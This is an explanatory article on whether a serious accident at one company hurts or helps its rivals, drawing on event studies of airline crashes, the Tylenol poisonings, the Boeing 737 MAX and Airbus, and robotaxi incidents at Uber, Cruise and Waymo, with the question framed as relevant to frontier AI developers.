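# Whether a Fatal Accident at One Developer Slows Its Rivals or Helps Them

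## How can one company's accident affect its rivals?

When a company's product kills or injures someone, the consequences usually extend beyond that company. Passengers, patients, officials or lenders may also treat its rivals differently, even though the rivals had no part in the accident. Rivals are companies that compete with it for customers or to be first with a technology. Any such effect of one company's accident on another, good or bad, is a spillover. Researchers have studied spillovers mostly among airlines, drug makers, chemical producers and carmakers. How an accident affects rivals is now also a question for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

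An accident at one company can harm its rivals through contagion, in which customers, regulators or investors come to distrust the whole industry. It can also help them through switching, in which customers, investors or staff leave the company that had the accident for a competitor.

An accident usually hurts and helps rivals at the same time. After a crash, some passengers book with another airline and some don't fly, and Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found traces of both reactions in the share prices of airlines that had not crashed. The net effect on a rival depends on which reaction is larger, and that varies a lot between industries. Bankruptcies give a rough idea of how much, though a bankruptcy need not make anyone afraid of the product. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*,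 found that a bankruptcy announcement lowered the combined value of the bankrupt firm's competitors by 1% on average, and by more where the industry had heavy debts or where competitors' shares tended to move with those of the bankrupt firm. In industries with little debt and only a few large firms, competitors instead gained about 2.2%, according to EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*. When few firms remain, each can expect a large share of the lost firm's business.

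### The channels

An accident affects rivals most visibly through customers. Rivals suffer when customers cannot tell the companies in an industry apart. Travellers cannot inspect an engine and patients cannot test a pill, so a fault in one brand can damage the industry's collective reputation, meaning the public's trust in all its members. Rivals benefit when customers still need the product and think only one maker's product has the fault.

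Rivals' gains from an accident can be brief. In 1982, seven people in Chicago died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that contained cyanide (EBSCO, *Seven People Die After Taking Cyanide-Laced Tylenol*). *Total recall* (Retail Brew, 2022) reports that Tylenol's share of its market fell from 37% to 7% but recovered to 30% a year later, so competing painkillers had lost about three quarters of the share they had gained. Customers were probably more willing to return because the deaths were murders, not the result of a manufacturing fault.

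Regulators can act against the failing company or product alone (a targeted measure) or bind its rivals as well (an industry-wide measure). A targeted measure removes or weakens a competitor. An industry-wide measure makes every company spend money or time, although a rival that already meets the new standard may gain on those that don't. The Tylenol deaths led to strict packaging rules for all over-the-counter medicines, and Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992) studied how share prices responded in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices*. Johnson & Johnson, which made Tylenol, lost about 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion. The market value of 28 other drug companies held up around the poisonings but fell later, around the proceedings on packaging, by an average of $310 million per company. Their combined loss was $8.68 billion, nearly four times Johnson & Johnson's,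 and the timing suggests that regulation, rather than frightened customers, caused it.

Courts and insurers work more slowly. A judgment against one company can set a precedent that other injured people use against its rivals, and an insurer that has just paid a large claim may raise premiums for the whole line of business. Insurers can also favour a careful rival. *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility* (2020) lists higher premiums for firms with weaker safety standards, along with penalties and lawsuits, among the forces that discipline companies. But higher premiums for less careful firms give the safer company lower costs than its competitors only if the insurer can tell which companies are careful.

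After an accident, investors may demand a higher return from every company in an industry that suddenly looks dangerous. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* reports a similar effect among lenders: companies that borrowed in the two years surrounding a competitor's bankruptcy paid significantly higher spreads (the margin a lender charges above a benchmark rate), though the effect was milder in industries with few firms. But an investor who loses faith in the company that failed, and still believes in the technology, may put the money into a rival. For a company that relies on outside funding while it develops a product, investors' reactions could easily matter more than customers' reactions.

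An accident can harm rivals through shared suppliers. If the component that failed is one the rival also buys, the rival has to stop as well. If the failed company was the supplier's biggest customer, its collapse may push up the price the rival pays. But cancelled orders also free parts, factory slots and computing capacity, which a rival needs to serve the failed company's customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) describes how the Chinese AI developer Moonshot AI temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions after it released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded its serving capacity. A rush of customers from a failed competitor would run into the same limit.

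The last channel is technological learning, which is what rivals infer about their own product from another company's failure. A rival's engineers may discover that their design shares the flaw and have to stop and rebuild it, even if no customer or regulator has asked. Or they may learn which design to avoid without having an accident themselves. One accident report can easily delay a rival by six months and also prevent a later disaster. The effect depends largely on how similar the two products are and how much the investigators publish.

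### When switching outweighs contagion

Suppose firm A has 40 customers and firm B has 60. After an accident at A, 20 of A's customers leave. Of these, 12 go to B and 8 give up the product. Whether B gains customers overall depends on how many of its own the accident scares off. If 10% (6 people) quit, B ends with 60 + 12 − 6 = 66. If 25% (15 people) quit, B ends with 57. B breaks even if 20% quit, since that is 12 people, the same number it gained from A.

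In symbols, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of customers that A and B had before the accident. Let *q* be the share of A's customers who leave, *s* the share of those leavers who move to B, and *d* the share of B's own customers who quit. B gains customers if

*q* × *s* × *a* > *d* × *b*, or equivalently *d* < *q* × *s* × *a* / *b*.

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.6 × 40 / 60 = 0.2.

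This condition leaves out potential first-time buyers. *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals* (Cawley and Rizzo, 2005) includes them. In its version, for medicines that leave the market, the patients who switch must outnumber the existing users who quit plus the new users who never start. If B expected *n* newcomers and the accident deters a share *z* of them, B needs *q* × *s* × *a* > *d* × *b* + *z* × *n*. For example, if B expected 20 newcomers and a quarter of them stay away, it breaks even when about 12% of its existing customers quit, instead of 20%. In a young industry, most future customers have not bought anything yet, so this term can be much larger than the others.

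Relative size also matters a great deal. If A has the 60 customers and B the 40, then at the same rates 18 people move to B, which can lose up to 45% of its own customers before it is worse off. If A has only 5 customers and B has 95, B breaks even if it loses about 1.6%. A dominant company therefore has little to gain and a lot to lose from an accident at a small competitor.

The example also shows why "helped" is ambiguous. In the bad case, B drops from 60 customers to 57 and loses revenue, but the whole market shrinks from 100 customers to 77, so B's share rises from 60% to 74% and its lead grows.

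### What "slowed" and "helped" can refer to

Besides sales and market share, an accident can change a rival's share price, permits, research speed, or safety investment (the money, time or speed it gives up to make an accident less likely). Some of these can improve while others worsen. A rival might sign up thousands of new customers in the same month that a regulator freezes its application for a new product, and its shares might fall because investors care more about the freeze. In the Tylenol case, makers of other painkillers gained market share while drug makers' shares lost value, although these were not necessarily the same companies.

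These effects also take different amounts of time to appear. Share prices react within minutes and customers within days. Permits take weeks or months, and research programmes may take years to show any change. A company can also be slowed without being harmed. If it delays a launch to run more tests, its shareholders may regret the delay, but the tests may prevent an accident.

### How an event study works

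Much of the evidence about rivals comes from event studies. An event study measures how a share price moved around an event, after removing the movement that one would have expected from the market as a whole. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the standard procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Fix the date of the event and an event window around it, often the day of the news and the day after, since news may break once the exchange has closed.
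2. Choose the companies, in this case the rivals.
3. Estimate how each company's share normally moves with the market, for example over the 120 trading days before the window. The usual model is: expected return = α + β × market return, where α and β are constants that the researcher estimates for each share.
4. Subtract the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return, the part that the market's movement cannot explain.
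5. Average the abnormal returns across the companies, add them up over the days of the window, and check whether the total is larger than ordinary daily noise would produce.

Suppose a rival's share has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. On the day after the accident, the market falls by 1% and the rival's share falls by 4%. The expected return is −1.5%, so the abnormal return is −2.5%, or a loss of $500 million for a company worth $20 billion. *Econometrics of Event Studies* (Kothari and Warner, 2006) describes the abnormal return as a direct measure of the unexpected change in shareholders' wealth. If rivals' abnormal returns are negative, investors expect contagion to outweigh switching, and if they are positive, investors expect the opposite. A result near zero can mean that neither effect occurred or that both were large and cancelled out.

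The method has serious limits. It captures what investors expect over a few days, and they may be wrong. Cawley and Rizzo object that share-price studies of drug withdrawals may not reflect what patients go on to take. Initial losses and gains also fade. After the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, other chemical producers suffered small losses that later gains completely offset, according to Kalra, Henderson and Raines in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*. In the American recalls covered by *Product recalls and security prices* (2017), competitors' shares rose at the announcement, but their cumulative abnormal returns were no longer statistically significant afterwards.

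Watching for longer doesn't solve this, because ordinary price movements soon hide the effect. MacKinlay calculated that a sample of 50 companies gives a 94% chance of detecting a true effect of 1% with daily data, 35% with weekly data and only 12% with monthly data. Few industries have close to 50 listed rivals.

The effect of a single accident on rivals' share prices is hard to measure, even over a short window. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, show that the standard method works well for short windows and many randomly timed events, but can mislead when markets are turbulent or when the study relies on one date. They re-examined a 2016 study that had reported large effects on the share prices of politically connected companies during the 2008 financial crisis. The effects disappeared when they compared those companies with a portfolio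 of other shares that had previously moved in the same way. Kothari and Warner also warn that the returns of companies hit on the same date are not independent, so twenty rivals that fall together provide much less evidence than twenty separate observations.

The event also has to be a surprise. If investors already see a 60% chance of a rule that would cost a company $100 million, its value has dropped by $60 million before the regulator decides, and an event study of the decision day measures only the other $40 million. MacKinlay says event studies have been less successful for regulation because politicians debate new rules for a long time. The Tylenol estimate has some of this weakness, though the packaging rules came quickly for regulation. I trust the finding that drug makers lost value around the time of the rules more than the exact figure of $310 million each.

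Finally, a company without listed shares has no share price to study, and until recently the leading specialist AI developers were unlisted. SpaceX, which builds AI models as well as rockets, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) calls Anthropic the first major AI lab to go public. OpenAI has ruled out a listing in 2026, according to Stan's *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (2026). Anthropic's shares will not have traded for 120 trading days until about May 2027. Until then, a researcher would have to assume that they move one for one with the market, which MacKinlay advises against unless there is no alternative.

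The substitutes for a developer's own share price are poor. For Anthropic and OpenAI, Taboga used futures that traded on cryptocurrency exchanges before any listing, and cautions that thin trading may limit how informative those prices are. The share prices of big technology companies offer an indirect signal, since Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, and Amazon has invested in both. But if OpenAI had an accident and its customers moved to Anthropic, Amazon would lose on one stake and gain on the other, so its share price might hardly move.

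## Do airlines and aircraft makers gain when a rival's plane crashes?

Airlines are much easier to study than AI developers. Dozens are publicly traded, crashes happen without warning on scattered dates, and timetables show which airlines compete with each other. Economists used the timetables to separate switching, where passengers move to a rival, from contagion, where the crash hurts rivals too.

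### Which airlines gain, and after which crashes

Passengers who avoid the airline that crashed can only switch to one that flies where they want to go. So the more routes a rival shares with the crashed airline, the more it should gain from these passengers. Fear of flying should hurt every airline, including those that share no routes with the crashed airline.

Bosch and colleagues turned this idea into a regression. They measured how far each airline's markets overlapped with those of the airline that crashed, and related that overlap to the abnormal return on the airline's shares:

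abnormal return = *c* + *m* × overlap

The constant *c* is the predicted return of an airline with no overlap. Such an airline has no passengers to gain from the crashed one, so a negative *c* indicates contagion. A positive slope *m* indicates switching. The following numbers are invented. If *c* is −0.5%, *m* is 2%, and overlap runs from 0 to 1, an airline that shares no routes with the crashed one loses 0.5%, one with an overlap of 0.25 breaks even, and one with an overlap of 0.75 gains 1%, differences that an average over all the rivals would not show.

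Bosch and colleagues found evidence for both effects in a small sample, 22 crashes of airlines listed in New York, according to Spruit's (2016) master's thesis, *From Airplane Crash to Stock Price Crash*, which tabulates earlier results. The crashed airlines lost 1.17% of their value on the first day and 2.67% over the first three, so rivals did not have much to gain. The constant also combines several kinds of contagion, so a negative constant doesn't prove that passengers became afraid. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025) point out in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* that investors may expect insurers to raise premiums for all airlines and regulators to tighten the rules.

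Overlap helps to explain which rivals gain. The number of deaths helps to explain which crashes they gain from. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals' shares rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after large disasters. Spruit lists the figures, which come from 113 crashes of American airlines:

- After crashes with fewer than 10 deaths, rivals gained 1.27% over ten trading days and 1.56% over fifteen.
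- After crashes with 10 to 99 deaths, rivals lost between 0.52% and 1.38%, depending on how long one watches.
- After crashes with more than 100 deaths, rivals had lost 1.01% by the next day and 0.77% by the fourth.

Over all 113 crashes, rivals lost only 0.24% by the second day, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

The usual explanation is publicity. A crash that kills two hundred people leads the news for weeks and makes people think about flying in general, whereas one that kills two is a short news item about one airline. This is plausible, but the figures don't fit it perfectly. Rivals' losses after medium-sized crashes were at least as large as after the worst disasters and lasted longer, which wouldn't be expected if contagion simply grew with the number of dead. Crashes with few deaths also tend to involve small planes and small airlines, so the apparent effect of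 the death toll may partly be an effect of size.

In Spruit's own sample, which covers airlines from several continents from 1962 to 2016, the effect on rivals also depends on the death toll. *The financial market effects of international aviation disasters* reports significant contagion to the share index of the whole aviation sector, and more volatile share prices after crashes that killed more people.

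Fares and passenger numbers after crashes between 1984 and 1997 suggest that few passengers changed airlines. After a large carrier's crash, other large carriers gained no detectable number of its passengers, and small carriers lost some of their own. Large carriers also do not seem to have cut fares to win customers from a large rival that had crashed. Small carriers raised their fares after a small rival's crash, perhaps because they expected its customers to switch to them and pay more for an airline that seemed safer.

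A rival can therefore profit from a crash by charging more, even if it doesn't carry many more passengers. A crash can also hurt some rivals more than others. After a crash at a large airline, small airlines lost passengers, while the other large airlines were little affected.

### Aircraft makers before the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers sell to airlines, which are much better informed than passengers. Airlines employ engineers, read accident reports and can tell a design fault from a pilot's error, so one would expect them to punish a maker only when its plane was at fault.

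Share price evidence is broadly consistent with this. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk 1987) found that a manufacturer lost $21.3 million of market value on average after a fatal crash that put the structural integrity of its aircraft in question. By Chalk's estimate, the expected costs of regulation and lawsuits did not account for all of this loss. The remainder presumably reflects airlines that buy elsewhere or demand a discount. A rival maker could hope to capture that part, but the loss doesn't establish that any rival gained.

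A later study by Krieger and Chen (2015), which Cró and colleagues summarise, found that makers' shares fell by about half a percent after an accident. The shares kept drifting down for weeks if the maker might have been at fault, and recovered if it wasn't. Spruit found no significant effect on manufacturers overall, as one would expect from a sample that mixes both kinds of crash.

Passengers seem to care less about the type of aircraft, or to forget sooner. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10, made by McDonnell Douglas, crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. In *After the Crash*, Barnett and Lofaso (1983) used market-share data from the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the American regulator, to estimate how much traffic had moved to other types of aircraft, correcting for factors that would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. They detected no resistance to flying the DC-10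 less than a year after the crash.

Passengers soon flew on the DC-10 as before. If they had refused, airlines would have had to replace it whatever their engineers thought, and rival makers could have gained. Any lasting benefit to rivals therefore had to come from the airlines' own decisions about what to order, which take years to show up in deliveries.

### The 737 MAX from Airbus's side

The Boeing 737 MAX is a much stronger test. Boeing announced it in 2011 in response to the Airbus A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's best-selling plane. Divakaruni and Navarro (2025), in *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing*, describe how the new engines had to sit further forward and higher, which made the aircraft less stable, and how Boeing compensated with flight-control software that relied on a single sensor. If the sensor misread the plane's angle, the software could activate when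 it shouldn't.

A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators left the MAX in service after the first crash and grounded it worldwide within days of the second. The United States kept it grounded until November 2020.

It is hard to think of better conditions for switching than those of 2019. The market had two big sellers, Boeing and Airbus, with similar products. The fault lay in Boeing's own design, and regulators grounded the MAX but not the A320neo. If a rival can ever take over a competitor's business after such a failure, Airbus should have done so then.

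Airbus (2020) reported a record 863 deliveries in 2019, up from the 800 for 2018 given in FlightGlobal's *Airbus achieves 768 net orders, 863 deliveries, for 2019* (2020). But the A320 family, which competes most directly with the MAX, accounted for only 16 of the 63 additional planes (642, up from 626). Another 28 were A220s, a smaller model that Airbus took over in July 2018, so the A220's 2018 figure covers only half a year. The long-range A350 contributed 19. Airbus had also raised production in each of the previous 16 years, so some increase would have come anyway.

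Net orders (new orders minus cancellations) followed a similar pattern, rising less than 3%, from 747 to 768, according to Airbus's annual results. This probably understates demand for its smaller planes, because Airbus decided in 2019 to stop making the giant A380, and it had 363 cancellations in total that year. The A320 family alone took 654 net orders, as Aviation Week's *Airbus delivers strong 2019 commercial aircraft performance* reports, and the new long-range A321XLR sold especially well. Some of those buyers may have turned away from Boeing, but the A321XLR was also attractive in its own right, and we can't separate the two motives using order totals.

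The main obstacle to switching from Boeing to Airbus was the queue. At the end of 2019 Airbus had 7,482 undelivered aircraft on order, or 8.7 years of work at that year's pace. An airline that gave up its place in Boeing's queue and joined the end of Airbus's might have waited until the late 2020s. Airlines can get planes sooner from leasing companies or other airlines, but prices climb steeply when many airlines want the same planes.

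Divakaruni and Navarro cite an estimate that Boeing paid $21 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees. That is about a thousand times Chalk's average loss, though the dollars were worth less and the figure covers two crashes and a long grounding. The same estimate puts indirect losses from 1,200 cancelled MAX orders at up to $60 billion. Some of the airlines that cancelled may have bought from Airbus later. Others wanted fewer planes because they had lost so many passengers in the pandemic.

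Airbus had 9,310 aircraft on order at the end of September 2026, according to CAPA's *Airbus reports 547 commercial aircraft deliveries, 1174 gross orders for 9M2026*, and was aiming for about 870 deliveries that year. Its backlog was 24% larger than in 2019, but its planned deliveries were less than 1% higher, so the wait had grown to 10.7 years at the planned pace. By the end of October, Airbus had taken 1,305 net orders for the year and delivered 621 planes, according to Orient Aviation's *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October* (2026). To reach its target, it needed to deliver 160 in December alone, which would be a record (Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026)).

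So Airbus expects to deliver about as many planes as in 2019, even after two fatal crashes, a 20-month grounding and the 2024 incidents at Boeing, its only large competitor. This is partly because the pandemic forced Airbus to cut production and then rebuild it. More recently, Airbus has been short of engines, and in early 2026 it named the engine maker Pratt & Whitney as the main constraint on A320neo production. Boeing's MAX uses CFM engines, so a slowdown at Boeing doesn't free up any of the Pratt & Whitney engines Airbus is waiting for.

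Boeing is still selling aircraft. In October 2026 it took 165 orders and delivered 46 aircraft, according to CAPA's *Boeing reports 165 commercial aircraft orders and 46 deliveries for Oct-2026*. Airbus took 202 orders before cancellations and delivered 74. Boeing had 45% of the two companies' new orders but only 38% of their deliveries. One month is a short period in a business where a single customer can order 75 planes at once, but these figures suggest that airlines haven't abandoned Boeing.

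### Share prices after the crashes and after the 2024 incidents

Share prices might reveal switching that doesn't show up in deliveries, because investors can price in a gain long before Airbus delivers an extra plane. On 5 January 2024 a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but more incidents with Boeing aircraft followed. Cró and colleagues studied eight events from the first half of that year, none of them fatal, and estimated the average abnormal returns of the aircraft makers and of 55 listed airlines.

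| | From the day before to the day after | From the day before to five days after |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.69% | −6.30% |
| Airbus | +2.11% | +3.86% |
| Embraer (Brazil) | +2.50% | +3.64% |
| All 55 airlines | −0.48% | −0.80% |
| Airlines with an above-median share of Boeing planes | −1.47% | −2.21% |
| Airlines with a below-median share of Boeing planes | +1.15% | +1.57% |

The result for all airlines together is indistinguishable from zero. But airlines that relied on Boeing lost value and the others gained a little, although the evidence for the gain is weaker. Cró and colleagues mention Wizz Air and easyJet, low-cost airlines that fly only Airbus planes, among those whose shares rose. Airlines with poor safety records lost 1.91% over the shorter period. Investors seem to have considered how closely each airline was connected to the problem, much as they did with route overlap in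 the study by Bosch and colleagues. Here, though, a close connection hurt an airline, because it meant owning the same planes instead of competing for the same passengers.

The door-plug failure had the clearest effect. Over the longer period Boeing lost 10.95% and Airbus gained 8.53%. Most of the other estimates deserve less weight. Three of the incidents happened on consecutive trading days, 7, 8 and 11 March, so the study counts some of the same price movements three times. Its statistical tests are designed for overlapping events, but the averages still give extra weight to one bad week for Boeing. Two other incidents fell on a weekend. Embraer's largest gain, 7.44%, came around the discovery of an open cargo door after a landing. That is nearly five times its gain around the door-plug failure, which suggests that other news moved the shares. Without that event, Embraer's average over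 the shorter period falls from 2.50% to 1.79%.

Still, Airbus rose around all eight events. The fatal crashes seem to have affected rivals differently. In *The 2018/19 Boeing 737 Max crashes*, Witting (2020) studied the share prices of Boeing, Airbus and several airlines, and found negative reactions among both manufacturers and airlines. The death toll may explain the difference. Hundreds of people died in 2018 and 2019 and nobody did in 2024, so the two studies of aircraft makers match Ho and colleagues' finding that rival airlines gain when an accident is minor and lose when it is a disaster.

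The evidence for that reading is thin. Witting's finding concerns the manufacturers as a group, and a large fall at Boeing could produce it even if Airbus's shares had barely moved. It also rests on only two crashes. Another difference between 2018–2019 and 2024 is that by 2024 investors had years of evidence that Boeing had problems of its own, whereas after the first crash many of them may not have known whom to blame. Collings, Corbet and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of negative reputational contagion on international airlines*, found that the second crash significantly affected the shares of leasing companies and of airlines that had ordered many MAX aircraft, particularly low-cost ones. Analysts' errors in predicting share prices indicated that the first crash had surprised the industry, which recognised its wider consequences only after the second.

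### What the missing planes did to fares

The grounding took planes away from airlines that had done nothing wrong, so researchers can use it to study what happens when customers want to switch suppliers and can't. Before March 2019, Southwest operated about two thirds of U.S. airlines' MAX flights, and American and United operated the rest. Divakaruni and Navarro tracked individual aircraft by their radio signals to calculate how much of each airline's flying on each route had used the MAX. They compared the change in fares on routes where an airline had flown the MAX with the change on routes where it hadn't.

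On Southwest's affected routes, where the MAX had done about 10% of the flying on average, fares rose by 1.7%, or roughly $4. That increase was five times the extra cost of flying older planes that burn more fuel. For a route that Southwest had flown only with the MAX, the estimate implies an increase of about 17%. At American and United, fares rose roughly in line with costs.

The difference was spare capacity. In the model that Divakaruni and Navarro use, the price of a ticket has three parts:

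fare = cost of carrying one more passenger + cost of finding room for that passenger + markup

An airline with idle planes can add seats at almost no cost. As the fleet approaches full use, each additional seat has to come from another profitable flight, and the middle term rises sharply. American and United had several types of aircraft and used them less intensively, so they could fill the gap. Southwest flew only 737s and was already using them heavily.

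Some competitors on the same routes also raised their fares. Southwest's increase was less than half as large when measured against other airlines on the same route, as one would expect if those airlines had raised their prices too. They gained from Southwest's trouble without needing more planes.

Hardly any additional planes were available, either. Among US carriers, only American Airlines could add aircraft after the grounding, because it was due to receive some Airbus A320s it had ordered long before. After the 2024 incidents, Ryanair was in the same position as Southwest. It relied on Boeing, had to postpone 30% of its deliveries, and cut its planned flights. An unhappy customer in that position doesn't switch to the rival manufacturer, at least not for years.

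### How a waiting list hides both effects

The customer example in the first section assumed that the rival could serve everyone who wanted to switch to it, but Airbus could not. In that example, firm B gained 12 customers from firm A, lost six of its own and grew from 60 to 66. If B has room for only two more than its original 60, it ends up with 62 and the other four wait.

In the bad case, where 15 of B's customers quit, B shrank to 57. But if 30 people were already waiting, B fills the empty places from the queue and again ends up with 62. In symbols, if *k* is the number of additional customers that B has room for and *w* is the number already waiting, then

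change in B's customers = the smaller of *k* and (*q* × *s* × *a* − *d* × *b* + *w*)

where *q* × *s* × *a* is the number of A's customers who want to move to B and *d* × *b* is the number of B's customers who quit. When *w* is large, the answer is *k* whatever the accident did. A mild scare and a severe one leave B with the same sales.

This is roughly Airbus's situation, so its deliveries are poor evidence for or against either effect. They would have been much the same whether the MAX crashes had sent hundreds of airlines to Airbus or frightened away some of its own customers. Orders are more informative, although they leave out any airline that saw a nine-year wait and didn't try to order. Share prices are also more informative than deliveries, because a longer queue lets Airbus charge later customers more and offer fewer discounts, which investors value even if production stays the same.

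Rivals can expand faster in some industries than in others. A company with a half-empty factory, or a software company with spare servers, could take over a competitor's customers within weeks, so the small change in Airbus's sales doesn't imply that the change would be small there too. For AI developers, the limit on expansion would be computing capacity. A rival's gain also depends on how many sellers share it. An airline that stops buying Boeing's large jets can essentially turn only to Airbus. In a market with ten suppliers, each rival's share of the gain might be too small to notice.

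The results on fault and on who shares the product probably carry over better, because they don't depend on the queue. Investors marked down airlines that owned Boeing planes and makers whose own design was in doubt, and mostly spared the others. They could fairly easily find out who was exposed, since investigators publish the causes of crashes and anyone can look up an airline's fleet. Outsiders have less reason to spare a rival when they can't check whether its product has the same flaw.

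A long waiting list also protects the company that had the accident. Many of Boeing's customers stayed because they would have lost their place in its queue and had to join the back of Airbus's. Boeing paid heavily for the MAX accidents, but it would probably have paid more if Airbus had had planes available.

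## Why did one robotaxi failure help a rival in California and another halt rivals in China?

Companies that run robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, depend on officials much more than airlines do. A robotaxi company needs a permit to test, usually another to carry passengers without a driver, and often one more before it enters a new city. After an accident, a regulator can therefore let rivals expand or stop them.

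Cruise lost its permits in California in 2023, while its rival Waymo kept growing. In China, a breakdown at Baidu in 2026 stopped its rivals from expanding for about three months. Neither event killed anyone, but accidents involving an Uber test car in Arizona and a Xiaomi car in China did.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off when Uber's software was driving, and the employee behind the wheel was looking at a phone.

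Uber stopped its tests in every city. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state but did not restrict other companies. A few of them paused anyway. Toyota stopped its most automated tests on American public roads, partly because it worried about how the news would affect its test drivers. The start-up nuTonomy stopped in Boston at the city's request. The chip maker Nvidia, which also supplied Uber, suspended its own road tests, and its shares fell by almost 8% that day, when technology shares fell by about 3% overall. These pauses lasted from a few weeks to several months. Waymo, a sister company of Google, and General Motors (GM), which owned Cruise, kept testing.

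The public became more wary. AAA, the American motorists' association, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The share who said yes rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, and it was still 71% in early 2019. But it had been 78% at the start of 2017, so the rise undid only about two thirds of the previous year's improvement. A Tesla driver using the car's driver assistance also died in California five days after Herzberg, so Uber's crash may not explain the whole rise.

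This fear had little effect on sales, because almost nobody was selling driverless rides in early 2018 and rivals had no customers to gain or lose. Waymo opened a paid service near Phoenix, in the same state, nine months after the crash. Uber returned to limited testing at about the same time, and in December 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, in which it also invested $400 million. The pandemic had hurt Uber's main business by then, so the crash was probably only one reason for the deal. Still, a competitor gained much of Uber's self-driving staff and technology, even without customers switching.

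### Cruise and Waymo, 2023

By August 2023 Waymo and Cruise both had permission to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. They ran similar services on the same streets, so a passenger could easily have switched between them.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

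The next day, Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In a November 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report about the crash with the federal road-safety agency and agreed to pay $500,000.

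On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test without a driver and to carry the public, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise is the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

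Waymo kept its permits, but Cruise's accident may have made Waymo's next approval harder to get. In January 2024, Waymo asked to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco. Local governments objected, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether driverless services may charge fares, suspended the request for a review. The commission approved paid driverless rides in Los Angeles that March, and Waymo opened them to everyone there in November (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*).

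Waymo's paid rides grew from about 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 50,000 in May 2024, 100,000 that August and 200,000 in February 2025. By November 2025 it was giving more than a million a month in California alone, according to CBS News. A year later the total across all its cities exceeded half a million a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Other American rivals did less well. Early in 2024, the car-parts company Aptiv stopped funding Motional, its robotaxi venture with Hyundai, citing cost. Motional suspended its commercial rides that May. By the California State Assembly's count, the number of companies with a Californian permit to test with a driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36. Nobody can say how many left because of Cruise's failure, but that failure didn't help the industry as a whole.

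### California's order against Waymo, 2026

On 11 November 2026, three years after suspending Cruise, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It said these operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kenney, 2026, *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*). On 5 November three of Waymo's cars had driven into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. No one was hurt. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and made changes, but these evidently hadn't solved the problem.

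The order changed only Waymo's deployment permit, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Waymo then voluntarily stopped driverless freeway rides in other states. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

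Tesla and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, kept the permissions they already had. Tesla launched its service in the San Francisco area in 2025 with an employee in the driver's seat, and a ban on driverless freeway trips doesn't apply to such cars. Zoox began driving its robotaxi in Santa Monica two weeks after the order. So far only its employees and their families and friends can ride there, and Hall reports that Zoox will open a waiting list for the Los Angeles area in 2027.

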